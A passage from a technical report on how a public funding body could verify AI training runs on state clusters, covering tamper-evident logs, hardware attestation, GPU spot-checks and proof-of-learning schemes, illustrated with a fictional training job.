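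When a certificate log accepts a submission, it immediately returns a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed delay, usually 24 hours according to transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency*. A scheduler could give developers the same kind of receipt for each job. If the operator later left a job out of the log, the developer could show a receipt with no matching entry. But if the operator and the developer both want to hide a job, neither will produce the receipt. Finding such a job takes evidence from outside the log, such as a record of what every chip was doing.

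The designers of these logs do not claim to detect false entries. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client could insert garbage, and Mih calls a witnessed log of false records "a perfectly witnessed set of false records". In an email reproduced in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey similarly cautioned that his own design works only if the logging machine is honest when it writes an entry.

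A tamper-evident log does make lying harder. If the developer has to submit the hash of its first checkpoint when job 4417 starts on 3 March, a developer that plans to lie must have a false checkpoint ready that day, long before it knows what an accuser will allege. When better evidence turns up, such as a rerun of part of the training, the verifier can compare it with a statement that the developer can no longer withdraw.

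### From audit logs to AI records

*NovaFabric* (2026) traces chained hashes to Haber and Stornetta's 1991 work on timestamping documents, and Merkle had described his trees by then. Schneier and Kelsey adapted the chain to machines that an attacker might take over. Crosby and Wallach added efficient proofs that different versions of a log agree. Certificate Transparency uses essentially the same tree as theirs and, according to *Right to History* (2026), now protects billions of certificates.

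Most recent designs for AI change what goes into a log entry but keep the existing cryptography. *Right to History* records the actions of AI agents. *NovaFabric* seals the record of an agent's whole session with a signature, a timestamp and a Merkle log, and describes the signing methods as established prior art. A funding body therefore doesn't have to rely on new cryptography.

Some designs come closer to training records. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the developer posts one Merkle root per epoch (a pass through the training data) to cover that epoch's checkpoints. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) combines the logs of a machine-learning pipeline into a tree and publishes only the root on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties copy. The paper concludes that this turns editable records into evidence "that cannot be denied". The commitment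 to the logs cannot be denied, but whether they describe the training accurately can still be disputed.

### What the log gives away

Certificate logs are public, and Laurie and colleagues warn that outsiders can use them to find domain names that their owners never advertised. A public log of a cluster's workloads would expose project names, job sizes and working hours. Mih instead proposes that the operator keep the entries private and send witnesses only the signed roots.

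However, an outsider can guess a short entry from its hash, just as with a seed. If a job used at most 5,000 chips for at most 200 hours, there are only a million possible entries to try. This matters even with private logs, because the inclusion proof for job 4417 contains the hash of job 4416, which may belong to another developer. The operator should therefore add a long random string to each entry before hashing it. When the retention period ends, the operator can delete the string and the text together and keep the hash. This removes names and IP addresses, while the proofs for all other entries still work.

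Timing is harder to hide, because under Mih's scheme a witness learns how many entries the log has and how often the operator issues roots. If a single developer occupies the cluster, hourly roots reveal how many jobs the developer started each hour, and a series of overnight restarts suggests that a run is having problems. Mih permits the operator to add dummy entries so that the log grows at a constant rate, but doesn't specify how.

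Record length can also leak information, even when the operator encrypts the entries. An entry that lists 64 machines is longer than one that lists one, so anyone who can see the encrypted file can pick out the large jobs. Kao's solution is to hash each field to the same length and use the same number of fields for every event. With 12 fields of 32 bytes, every record would be 384 bytes plus a signature.

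A verifier sometimes needs to read several entries but not the whole log. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, each entry has its own encryption key, so an auditor given the keys for some types of entry can read those entries but not alter them. Crosby and Wallach's design lets the operator prove that a list of entries is complete. Entries can be flagged, and each branch of the tree records whether any entry below it is flagged. If the flag stood for the project "national-8b", the funding body could obtain all of that project's entries and confirm that the operator had withheld none. The search would still miss a job logged under another project's name.

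### Who should hold the roots

A witness that the operator runs is only a replica, in Mih's terms. On a state-run cluster, the same objection applies to a witness in another ministry if both answer to the same government. Filippo Valsorda points out that users of a trusted third party have to trust whoever will control it in the future, as well as whoever controls it now. For a state-run operator, an election or reorganisation can change who that is.

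The best holders are probably organisations that would gain from exposing a forgery. In the Korean contest, for example, the ministry could send every root to every competing team. An eliminated team would have its own evidence if the ministry rewrote the log in a winner's favour. The teams could hold these roots despite being rivals, because they would receive only a hash, the number of entries and a date, rather than another company's full records. At least one holder should be outside the country, since a government can pressure domestic companies and universities.

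Public clusters in different countries could also act as witnesses for each other. Schneier and Kelsey describe machines that record each other's latest hashes in their own logs, so that a rewritten log would no longer match the hashes held by the others. This would need little more than an agreement between the sites and a few lines of code at each one.

General-purpose witness services exist but are new. transparency.dev reports 15 dedicated devices with custodians around the world, though a single team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* lists an independent operator's testing and staging witnesses and says a production version is being built. A funding body that needs witnesses now should probably name its own in the grant agreement.

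Someone also has to keep the entries. If the operator destroys its log, the outside roots prove that a log of a certain size existed, but nobody can recover the entry for job 4417 from them. An encrypted copy with a court or a foreign research institute would protect against this, provided the operator doesn't hold the only key. Each developer should also keep its own entries, their random strings and the inclusion proofs, which together prove what the operator recorded about that developer's jobs even if the rest of the log is gone.

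## What hardware attestation says about a training job

A tamper-evident log preserves whatever hash a developer submits, even a false one. The hash would be more trustworthy if the machine that did the training computed it and signed it with a key that neither the developer nor the operator could read. Engineers call such a signed statement an attestation. Cloud customers already use attestations to find out what software a rented machine is running before they send it confidential data.

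### From power-on to a signed report

The maker puts a secret key into each chip at the factory and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the machine starts, it goes through a process called measured boot. It first runs a program from read-only memory, which hashes the next piece of firmware (the low-level software that operates a device) before starting it. That piece hashes the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. The machine adds each hash to a protected register by the same rule as in a hash chain, so later programs can add to the register but can't remove anything from it.

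Measured boot records what runs but does not block anything. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that a chip with secure boot runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Rollback protection also blocks versions that are too old, because they may have known flaws.

A training job needs further protection, because the operator's administrators control the operating system. A trusted execution environment shields a computation from everything else on the machine, including those administrators. Intel's version, TDX, does this for a whole virtual machine, which is an operating system running as a guest on a larger computer. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, combined TDX with an Nvidia H100. In simplified form, an attestation on their system goes like this:

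1. The processor hashes the image of the virtual machine and launches it.
2. The verifier, or someone acting for it, sends a nonce, which is a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The processor writes a report containing its measurements, the nonce and any data that the software in the virtual machine wants to add.
4. A small Intel program, itself in a trusted execution environment, checks the report and signs it with a key whose certificate leads back to Intel.
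5. The GPU supplies its own signed report on its firmware and settings.
6. The verifier checks the signatures and the nonce, then compares the measurements with reference values, meaning the hashes it expects to find.

The nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old report. Intel and Nvidia supply the reference values for their own components, but someone else has to supply them for the virtual machine. After these steps, the verifier knows what software the machine started with, but nothing about the training data or the resulting weights.

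### A signed statement for job 4417

A job can add its own hashes in step 3. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) ran a program in a trusted execution environment to train a model. The program hashed the dataset, the model's architecture and the finished weights, and had the hardware sign the result as a "proof of training". The models had between 12,000 and 15 million parameters and ran on a CPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues extended the method to language models on a GPU, and added the GPU's report and a hash of the tokenizer.

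For the fictional run, a statement along these lines might contain the following, again with invented and shortened hashes.

| Field | Value | What the verifier compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Training, job 4417 | The workload log |
| Nonce | 83d1 | The number that the funding body sent on 3 March |
| Virtual machine | 5b0e | The image that the operator published |
| GPU reports | c714, covering 512 chips | Nvidia's reference values |
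| Training code | 1fa9 | Source code that an auditor has read |
| Settings and seed | 6e42 | The developer's declaration |
| Tokenizer | 90bd | The developer's declaration |
| Starting weights | a05c | Random weights generated again from the seed |
| Training data | d3b8 | The declared dataset |
| Final weights | 2c97 | The file that the developer handed over |
| Signature | Covers every field above | The certificates of the chip makers |

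The row for the starting weights is an addition to the training statement that Chantasantitam and colleagues define, although their statement for fine-tuning includes the hash of the original model. A funding body that requires training from scratch should insist on this row, because without it the statement doesn't directly show where the run began.

If the run crashes on the third day, the restarted job needs its own statement, and its starting hash must match the hash of the last checkpoint before the crash. Statements can also cover changes to the model after training. A compressed copy of a model has a different hash from the original, so *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a program that compresses the model inside a trusted execution environment and attests to both hashes together. A similar statement can tie an answer to the model that produced it, as in *Trusted Model Environment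 for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), though this covers the model's use rather than its training.

The table goes beyond what either project built. The fictional run occupies 64 machines, each of which can attest only to its own share of the work. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across several machines to future research, partly because a verifier would have to deal with tampering with individual machines.

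### From the signature to the conclusion

A verifier has to accept five premises to conclude from this statement that the declared run produced the weights. The table shows how three systems deal with them. The third system, developed at Intel Labs, attests to each step in a model's production and publishes the statements in a transparency log, so that a verifier can notice missing or out-of-order steps. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes the system and reports a trial on the fine-tuning of two small language models.

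| Premise | Duddu and colleagues | Spoczynski and colleagues | Chantasantitam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key is genuine | Intel's certificate | Assumed, given good key management | Certificates from Intel and Nvidia |
| The hardware is intact | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| The measured code is the code that ran | Secured on the CPU | Secured on the CPU, with the GPU left out | Secured on one CPU machine with one GPU |
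| The code does what its author says | List of approved programs | Verifier's own expectations | Reference values from a trusted party |
| The dataset hash names the right data | Certificate from an outside body | Signed history of the dataset | Outside reference hash, plus attested preprocessing |

Checking a certificate is easy, but the verifier has to trust the chip's maker to have kept the keys safe, and for most states that maker is a foreign company. *The Half-Life of Trust* (2026) points out that makers fuse these keys into the chips, so no software update can replace them, and that a large enough quantum computer could recover them, which would let someone forge old attestations. A funding body can reduce this risk cheaply by entering each attestation's hash in a witnessed log when it receives the attestation. An attestation forged in 2040 and backdated to 2026 would then have no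 matching log entry from 2026.

The timing of the measurement determines whether it covers the code that ran. If the virtual machine fetches train.py from the developer's storage after it starts, the launch measurement is the same whatever the file contains. Duddu and colleagues avoid this with a measurement that includes hashes of the training script, the machine learning library and the other files the script relies on.

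Training data are harder to attest because they are usually too large for protected memory, so the host machine could present one version of a file for hashing and another for training. Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each record at the moment the program reads it, together with its position in the dataset, and multiply the hashes into one running value. The result doesn't depend on the order of reading, which suits training programs that pick records at random, but the verifier has to work out that order from the code and the seed.

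Hashing this way made the training of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, 5.6% slower than on the same machine without these measurements. When the dataset fitted into protected memory and needed only one hash, the slowdown was 0.014%. Larger models should suffer less, because the hashing takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record regardless of the model's size. With records of 1,024 tokens, as in the experiment, the fictional run would need

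2 × 10¹² ÷ 1,024 ≈ 1.95 × 10⁹ records

1.95 × 10⁹ × 2.44 milliseconds ≈ 1,320 hours on one processor core.

That is ten cores for the 132 hours of the job, on a cluster that probably has thousands.

The premise about what the code does may be the hardest to establish. A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. For example, a developer could store another model's weights in a file labelled as training data, and write a program that loads them just after hashing the random starting weights. Every hash in the statement would still be accurate. In Duddu and colleagues' scheme, the verifier keeps a list of approved programs and the claims each may make, but somebody still has to read a program before approving it. A public operator could make this easier by offering a standard training program that outsiders have audited, so that developers supply only settings and data. Developers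 with secret training methods would probably object.

A dataset hash has a similar limit, since it shows only that the bytes are the same. Duddu and colleagues rely on outside bodies to certify where a dataset comes from or what it is. Preprocessing also changes the hash, so once a developer tokenizes a dataset, it no longer matches the hash its publisher announced. Chantasantitam and colleagues solve this with a separate attestation that a measured program turned the published dataset into the tokenized one.

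### Attestation across many chips

The overheads above exclude the overhead of the protected mode itself, and support for that mode varies by chip generation. On the H100, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), it leaves both the GPU's memory and the direct links between GPUs unencrypted, so secure communication between GPUs has to go through the host processor. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both the memory and the links.

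The best measurements for Blackwell come from a company that works on confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained models of about 40 billion parameters on one machine with eight B200 chips, with the protected mode on and off. The mode slowed training by 11% to 13% in 16-bit arithmetic and by 24% in 8-bit arithmetic. The whole slowdown came from encrypting the traffic between the chips. If the fictional run lost 13% of its speed, it would take about 76,200 GPU-hours, which the grant would still cover.

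However, Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across several machines, where the loss could be much larger. The protected mode stops network cards from reading GPU memory directly, as they usually do, so data must pass through the host processors at both ends. Each GPU exchanges only about 10 gigabytes a second with its host in this mode.

Each step of the fictional run takes about 0.95 seconds and produces 16 gigabytes of gradients, at 2 bytes each. If the eight chips in a machine first combine their gradients over fast encrypted links, each chip must then send about 4 gigabytes to other machines and receive as much. This takes at least 0.4 seconds per step, though some of it could overlap with computation. On H100s, the traffic inside each machine would have to take the slow route too. Each chip would send about 32 gigabytes per step, which takes 3.2 seconds even at the B200's speed.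 By this rough estimate, the run would take more than three times as long.

A newer standard called TDISP would bring the network card into the protected environment and restore the shortcut, but Asad and Grunseid report that the necessary hardware and driver support is not yet available on their system. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that, on the later B300, the attestation available to a customer does not cover the control system of the network joining the GPUs.

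*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the report of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, concludes that current confidential computing is typically unsuitable for large-scale training. Commercial products for attested records do exist, such as EQTY Lab's software, which certifies which data and code a computation used, where it ran and who ran it. *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* (Morrison, 2025), a talk for the company, puts the computing overhead at 10% for a medical imaging example, which is weak evidence of the overhead for a run on 512 chips.

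### Spot-checks on older GPUs

Many public clusters have GPUs with no protected mode, such as Nvidia's A100. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) proposes using these GPUs for the heavy computation, without protection, while a trusted execution environment on the CPU checks a random sample of the results.

The design is for differentially private training, which limits what anyone can learn from a model about a single training example. The software caps each example's effect on the gradient and then adds random noise. These steps make the model worse, so a developer has a reason to skip them and claim to have done them.

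The CPU keeps the official copy of the weights and the optimizer's state. At each step the GPU computes a gradient and commits to it. Only then does the CPU decide at random, with a probability of 10%, whether to recompute it. The GPU can't know which steps the CPU will check, so the chance of catching at least one of *m* false gradients is

1 − (1 − 0.10)^*m*.

The CPU has a 10% chance of catching a single false gradient and a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50. Honestly computed gradients also differ slightly because of rounding, so the CPU tolerates small differences. It keeps a running total of the differences it finds, which limits how far a developer could steer the model through many small changes.

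On language tasks, the system was 4.4% to 14.9% slower than unchecked training, whereas training entirely on the CPU took eight to nine times as long. When the researchers tried to cheat with 50 false steps, they improved the model's scores by less than one point on every task except one, where the gain was about 2.3 points. They claim this result only for the attacks they tried and do not rule out better ones.

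It's unclear how well this would carry over to a run like job 4417. The tests used one GPU and small models. The cap on each example's effect also limits the damage from a false gradient, but ordinary pre-training has no such cap. The CPU also has to keep up with the GPU. Ge and colleagues lowered the checking rate to 2% and 5% on an image task where the CPU was 20 times slower, and the gap would be far larger with eight H100s. If the CPU could check only one step in a thousand, it would catch a developer who falsified 50 steps about 5% of the time, and one who falsified 5,000 steps, or 1% of the run, 99.3% of the time. These experiments don't show whether 50 steps are enough to pull a model's weights towards somebody else's.

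### Building verification into data centres and chips

Some researchers want future hardware to make such improvised solutions unnecessary. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, argues that attestation is now a patchwork of features, and that operators should extend it to cover a whole data centre. Aarne would add verifiable access controls and tamper-evident security cameras that third parties could view. This still requires research and precise standards, since a government can't easily mandate an undefined property, and a funding body can't easily require one in a contract for a new cluster.

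The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee proposals go further by adding a separate processor to each AI chip. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, this "guarantee processor" sits between the chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions passing in either direction. It could then sign claims about a workload, such as the total computation used to train a model, without revealing the details. A sealed enclosure surrounds both chips and erases their secret keys if somebody tampers with it. The paper expresses confidence that some version is feasible, but expects early versions to compromise on security.

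Petrie and Aarne aim for deployment by 2027, so that the large data centres now under construction can include the system. Building it into the chips themselves would be much slower. They estimate that the new chips would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years, from the day a manufacturer starts work, to displace older ones in leading AI development. Public clusters often keep their chips longer than that. Replacing the network card with one that does the checking would be quicker. New firmware, such as firmware that logs snapshots of the weights, would be quicker still, but it is only as secure as the chip it runs on.

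Adversarial testing of combined systems is also at an early stage. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to fit two eight-GPU H100 servers with several kinds of checks, including one that compares a list of declared jobs with measurements from the machines. Independent testers will then try to defeat the checks, and the results will be published whatever the outcome.

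### When the state holds the machines

The standard objection to all of these systems is that an owner with physical access to a machine may be able to defeat its protections. On a public cluster, the developer normally logs in remotely and never touches the hardware, so the objection is much weaker in a dispute between a funding body and a developer, unless someone on the operator's staff is helping the developer. Petrie and Aarne make a similar point about domestic regulation, where a cloud provider could act as a trusted intermediary.

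A funding body that trusts the operator may not need the protected mode. Each machine could use measured boot to attest that it started with the operator's standard software, which could then hash the job's code, data and checkpoints. Traffic between GPUs would stay unencrypted and fast. Administrators could read the developer's weights, as they already can on most clusters.

The protected mode is more useful when the funding body trusts the operator as an institution but doesn't want to rely on every employee. Far fewer people have the physical access and expertise to forge an attestation than have an administrator's password. For verification, Petrie and Aarne consider it enough for tampering to leave visible traces. An operator could therefore start with seals on its existing machines and regular outside inspections.

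The objection applies in full if the state itself is under suspicion. According to the workshop report, attestations from inside a data centre that a hostile state controls are unlikely to be sufficient on their own, and measurements from outside the machines are likely to be harder to manipulate. For example, if the Korean ministry ran the contest's machines, attested hashes could help it settle a dispute with a team. But a losing team that suspected the ministry of favouring a rival would have reason to ask for more, such as the right to inspect the seals.

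## Proof-of-learning: checkpoints as evidence that training took place

A verifier can also check a training run without attested hardware by repeating part of the work and comparing the results. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues turned this idea into a complete scheme and named it in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The scheme needs no special chips or changes to the training procedure, and it relies on checkpoints that most developers save anyway.

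The idea slightly predates the term "proof-of-learning". *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) proposed putting checkpoints and the list of training examples used between them into a Merkle tree, so that a verifier could recompute selected stretches of training. Berghoff assumed that the same inputs always produce exactly the same weights. On GPUs they often don't, so Jia and colleagues allowed for small differences in their check.

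### What the developer saves

A proof-of-learning has four parts. For the fictional run they would look like this:

| Part | Content | In the fictional run |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | The weights after every *k* steps, with the optimizer's state if it has one | The starting weights and 200 checkpoints, with *k* = 2,500 |
| Batch indices | Which training examples went into each batch | 500,000 lists |
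| Data signatures | A fingerprint of each batch, for which a hash is enough | 500,000 hashes, or 16 megabytes |
| Auxiliary information | Architecture, optimizer, loss function, learning rate and other settings | A few files |

The data signatures let the developer keep its data private until the verifier asks for a particular batch. Without them, a dishonest developer could wait to learn which stretch of training the verifier had picked and then look for data that made that stretch pass.

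The developer encrypts the proof so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and either has it timestamped or publishes it in a public ledger. The encryption stops other people from copying the proof, and the recorded date stops anyone who does get a copy from claiming to have had it first. On a public cluster, a witnessed log could supply the date.

### How the verifier checks it

The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the developer says they were random, the verifier runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each layer of the network to check whether its weights fit the declared distribution. In the original experiments, the test detected training after seven steps on average in one network and after a single step in another, when both were still barely better than guessing. But weights can fit the distribution without having been drawn at random. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023),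 in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, consider such tests loose enough for a dishonest developer to exploit, and instead have the developer commit to its random seed in advance.

A developer that started from an existing model has to supply a proof for that model too, and for each earlier model back to one with randomly initialized weights. In the Korean contest, Naver Cloud would have needed a training record from Alibaba. Longer chains are also less reliable, because if an honest proof passes 95% of the time, a chain of three passes only 86% of the time.

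The verifier then checks some of the stretches between checkpoints:

1. It measures how far the weights moved in each stretch and picks the largest movements in each epoch.
2. For each stretch it picked, it obtains the data from the developer and compares them with the signatures.
3. It loads the checkpoint at the start of the stretch and trains for *k* steps with the recorded batches and settings.
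4. It measures the distance between its own result and the next saved checkpoint, and accepts the stretch if the distance is no greater than a threshold, δ.

The usual measure is straight-line distance, with one dimension for each weight. For example, if a model had only two weights, saved as 0.500 and 0.300, and the verifier obtained 0.503 and 0.296, the distance would be

√(0.003² + 0.004²) = 0.005.

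*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition for a valid record in one line, which in plain notation is

distance(checkpoint *i* + 1, checkpoint *i* retrained on its recorded data) ≤ δ, for every *i*.

Checking only the largest movements saves work, and Jia and colleagues expected it to also expose forgeries. Honest training moves in small steps, but a record spliced from two unrelated runs has a jump in the middle. In their tests, the jump was about as large as the distance between two separately trained models. Checking the largest movement in each epoch was enough to find it, while checking one random step per epoch would have found it about once in 390 attempts.

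They designed this rule for networks that see the same data hundreds of times. Language models often see most of their data once, so the fictional run would count as a single epoch. Its largest movements would probably all come from the period when the learning rate was highest, so the verifier would learn little about the rest of the run.

### Where the threshold has to lie

Chips don't always add numbers in the same order, and the order affects the rounding. A verifier who repeats a training step therefore gets slightly different weights from those in the record. Each step starts from the previous step's weights, so the difference grows as the verifier repeats more steps. If the tolerance δ is smaller than this difference, honest developers fail verification.

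The upper limit comes from comparing independent runs, which use the same architecture and data but different starting weights and batch order. If δ were as large as the distance between two such runs, the verifier would accept an unrelated model. The scheme therefore requires

largest error in repeating an honest stretch < δ < distance between independent runs,

and it works well only if there is a wide gap between the two ends.

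Jia and colleagues measured the error from repeating single training steps and whole training runs. They used two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, and the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets, each of which has 50,000 small training pictures. Training lasted 200 epochs of 390 steps. Independently trained ResNet-20 models ended up about 71.4 apart. When the researchers repeated single steps, the largest error was about 0.1% of that distance. When they repeated all 78,000 steps from the same starting weights, with the batches in the same order, the error was 95.5% of that distance.

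Software settings that force the chips to calculate in a fixed order reduced the error for ResNet-20 to 56.9%, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. The settings made no difference for ResNet-50. Saving checkpoints more often worked better. With one checkpoint per epoch, which is common practice, the error stayed well below the distance between independent runs.

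The storage was small. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, so 200 checkpoints at 4 bytes per weight take up 216 megabytes. The cost of verification, as a share of the cost of training, is

checks per epoch × *k* ÷ steps per epoch.

With one check per epoch and *k* = 12, this is 12 ÷ 390, or about 3%. The verifier sees much more than 3% of the data, however, because it gets a new sample in every epoch. Over 200 epochs the expected share is

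1 − (1 − 12 ÷ 390)²⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%.

A developer with confidential data would have to show the verifier nearly all of it, unless the run passes through the data only once. In that case, the verifier sees just 3% of it.

These measurements are of little use for choosing δ for the fictional run, which has 30,000 times as many weights as ResNet-20 and far more steps between checkpoints than one epoch of those experiments. The verifier would have to measure both ends of the range again. For the lower end, it could repeat a few stretches of training that it knows to be honest, at 337 GPU-hours each. Measuring the upper end the original way would require a second complete run, which would use another 67,400 GPU-hours, about twice what remains of the grant after the declared run.

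Comparing hashes would not get around the problem, because even an honest rerun would produce a different hash.

### The argument that forging costs as much as training

Jia and colleagues consider a forger who has stolen a finished model and wants to claim it. They assume the forger knows the weights, the architecture, the settings and the full training dataset, but not the starting weights, the seeds or the order of the batches, and can't reproduce the noise of the original chips. They also assume the verifier is honest. A forgery succeeds only if it passes the check and takes fewer computing resources than training the model, since a thief who has to do the equivalent of a full training run gains nothing from the theft.

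The forger could try to work backwards from the final weights. In the plainest version of training, the weights before a step satisfy

old weight = new weight + learning rate × gradient at the old weight.

The old weights appear on both sides of the equation, so the forger has to guess them, calculate the gradient, correct the guess and try again. Testing one guess takes about as much computation as a training step, so reversing the whole run should take at least as much as training. In tests on a small network, it took roughly ten times as much or more. The weights reached by reversing 50 steps of the larger networks also failed the test for a random start.

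The forger also can't expect to guess the original checkpoints by luck. Jia and colleagues assume that each step independently adds a small random amount of noise. They prove that uncertainty about the path then grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially. If each step had only two possible outcomes, a run of 78,000 steps would have 2 to the power of 78,000 possible paths.

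The forger's remaining option is to work forwards, training a new model with little compute and steering it towards the stolen weights. Switching suddenly to the stolen weights would show up as a jump between checkpoints. Moving towards them gradually would need an unusual training rule that refers to the final weights, and the forger would have to declare this rule in the auxiliary information.

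Only part of this argument has been proved. Jia and colleagues' claim about working backwards is a conjecture that covers only one family of numerical methods, and their case against working forwards considers only the strategies they thought of. Later researchers produced records that passed the check with less computation than training requires. They included all seven designers of the original scheme, who worked with others on *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) to find out why the argument had failed.

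### Room inside the tolerance

One reason is that the check accepts any result within δ, whether or not chip noise caused the difference. The original scheme used one value of δ for the whole run, but the noise varies with the weights, settings, chips and software, so a value large enough for the noisiest honest step is too large for many others.

Fang and colleagues prove that for each step there is a smallest threshold that still accepts a given share of honest results, say 99%. Given an assumption about what forgeries look like, there is also a largest threshold that keeps the share of accepted forgeries below a chosen level. If the first is larger than the second, no threshold δ meets both requirements. The proof doesn't show how to calculate either one, because that would take a precise model of the noise in training, which they did not have.

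A more practical improvement is to judge the error relative to how far the weights moved. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the rerun and the saved checkpoint by the average distance the two versions travelled. If both travelled 10 units and ended 0.5 apart, the error is 5%. A limit of this kind also restricts how much the two movements can differ in direction. If the results differ by less than half of the shorter movement, the angle between the movements must be under 30 degrees. The verifier may also be able to skip the second complete run, because the error is no longer compared with the distance between independent runs.

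Fang and colleagues found that a relative threshold stopped all the attacks known at the time, but could not prove it was the best possible rule. Nguyen and colleagues still use a relative tolerance in their 2026 scheme.

Fang and colleagues also criticise the rule of checking only the largest movements. Checking part of a record is as good as checking all of it only if a false step anywhere causes at least one checked step to fail. The size of a movement does not show whether the other steps are valid, and finding a subset with the required property is an open problem. Berghoff had already concluded that only repeating the complete run gives certainty.

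### Many paths to the same weights

Better thresholds would not be enough to prove who trained a model. Suppose chips made no rounding errors and the verifier had enough compute to repeat every step. A record would then pass only if each step was valid. But whoever presented it might still not have trained the model, because other valid paths could lead to the same weights. Someone who could use the finished weights to find such a path with little compute would have a flawless record of training that never took place.

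For simple models with a single best solution, anyone who trains to the end reaches the same weights. Large neural networks have many good solutions, each with many routes to it. According to Fang and colleagues, nobody knew whether someone who already had one of these solutions could find a valid route to it with less computation than training takes. They traced this to unsolved problems in learning theory, and concluded that the scheme's security could not be formally proven at the time.

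In experiments, independently trained ResNet-20 models differed by about 71, more than the overall size of their weights (about 55 on the same scale), so a developer is unlikely to arrive at another's model by accident. The researchers also tried and failed to steer valid training towards a given model by reordering the data or inventing new data. They believed that no workable way to do this existed, but acknowledged that other attacks might exist.

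Different batches of data can also produce nearly the same update, because the gradient for a batch is an average over its examples. For instance, two examples with gradients of 0.1 and 0.3 have the same average as two with gradients of 0.2. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) concludes from this that a model's weights do not always identify the data it was trained on.

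Fang and colleagues recommend relying more on commitments and dates, which don't depend on learning theory. On a public cluster, these could be checkpoint hashes that the operator stored during the run, because an outsider who steals the model afterwards would have no hashes from that period. These hashes protect an honest developer's claim to have been first, whatever the answer to the open question. They are much weaker evidence against a developer that already had someone else's model before job 4417 started.

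### Later versions

Researchers have since tried to replace or strengthen the original check, which relies on a checkpoint saved every *k* steps. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and occasionally replay an update. They tested this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On the largest, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory.

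Liu and Sharma also prove a limit on the chance that cheating succeeds, but the proof depends on a trustworthy program that writes the record. In the fast version, this program runs on the developer's own machine, and its code is scrambled so that the developer can't imitate or alter it. They call this an engineering assumption. On a public cluster, the operator could run the program instead, which would help if the verifier trusts the operator more than the developer.

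Checking only the statistics of the gradients, without retraining, can miss a fabricated run. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on networks of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The statistics exposed strong tampering that affected every step, but a fabricated run that copied the statistics of a genuine one looked as normal as honest training, and only retraining caught it. The statistical check was also the most compute-intensive part, because the verifier needed a complete run of its own for comparison. In total, verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the model once, which for the fictional run would exceed the entire grant.

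### A developer that really did the training

Jia and colleagues intended proof-of-learning to settle ownership disputes, where the true developer and a thief both claim a model, and to check outsourced training, where a developer pays others to do part of the work. The argument that forging a proof takes at least as much computation as training applies to a cheat who wants to avoid that work, as a thief or a lazy contractor does.

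A funding body may also face this kind of cheating. A developer that fine-tunes a foreign model and claims to have trained it from scratch has skipped most of the work, and must fake a history for the part it skipped. The check on the starting weights and the requirement for an unbroken path are meant to catch this.

But suppose the developer did train 8 billion parameters from random values in job 4417, and used text that the grant excluded. The checkpoints, seeds and optimizer states are all real, and the hours in the workload log are correct. The developer only needs to falsify the data entries. Forging a record takes as much compute as training, but that does not deter this developer, because it has already done the training at the state's expense. It would also have 32,600 GPU-hours left in the grant, nearly half of what the original run used, to make the false entries consistent with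 the rest of the record.

Choi and colleagues therefore distinguish proof-of-learning from proving which data produced a model. Proof-of-learning only has to withstand methods of cheating that use less compute than training, while a proof of training data has to withstand any feasible method.

The original check still helps if the developer declares a different dataset from the one used, because a verifier who retrains on the declared dataset will probably end up far from the next checkpoint. It is less useful if the developer trained mostly on the declared text and hid a small amount of other data, since the hidden data may change the weights by no more than the tolerance.

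Some newer schemes are tied even more closely to ownership disputes. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) has the verifier construct artificial data that would reproduce each claimant's training path. The verifier then trains new models on those data and awards ownership to the claimant whose data give the most accurate models. This is a sensible way to choose between an owner and a thief, but a funding body normally has only one record and no rival claimant to compare it with.

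*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) considers a situation closer to a funding body's. It proposes a public trust that would supply training data to developers and use proof-of-learning to check that they had trained on nothing else. According to the paper, no method of choosing which checkpoints to verify had a formal security guarantee, and developers might not want to hand over their checkpoints. A funding body can at least address that reluctance by making access to the checkpoints a condition of the grant.

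## Proving which data were used, and the harder claim that no others were

Retraining on the declared data is weak evidence about any data the developer left out. This matters for grant conditions that forbid using certain data, such as personal health data, because a developer that broke such a condition has probably declared everything else.

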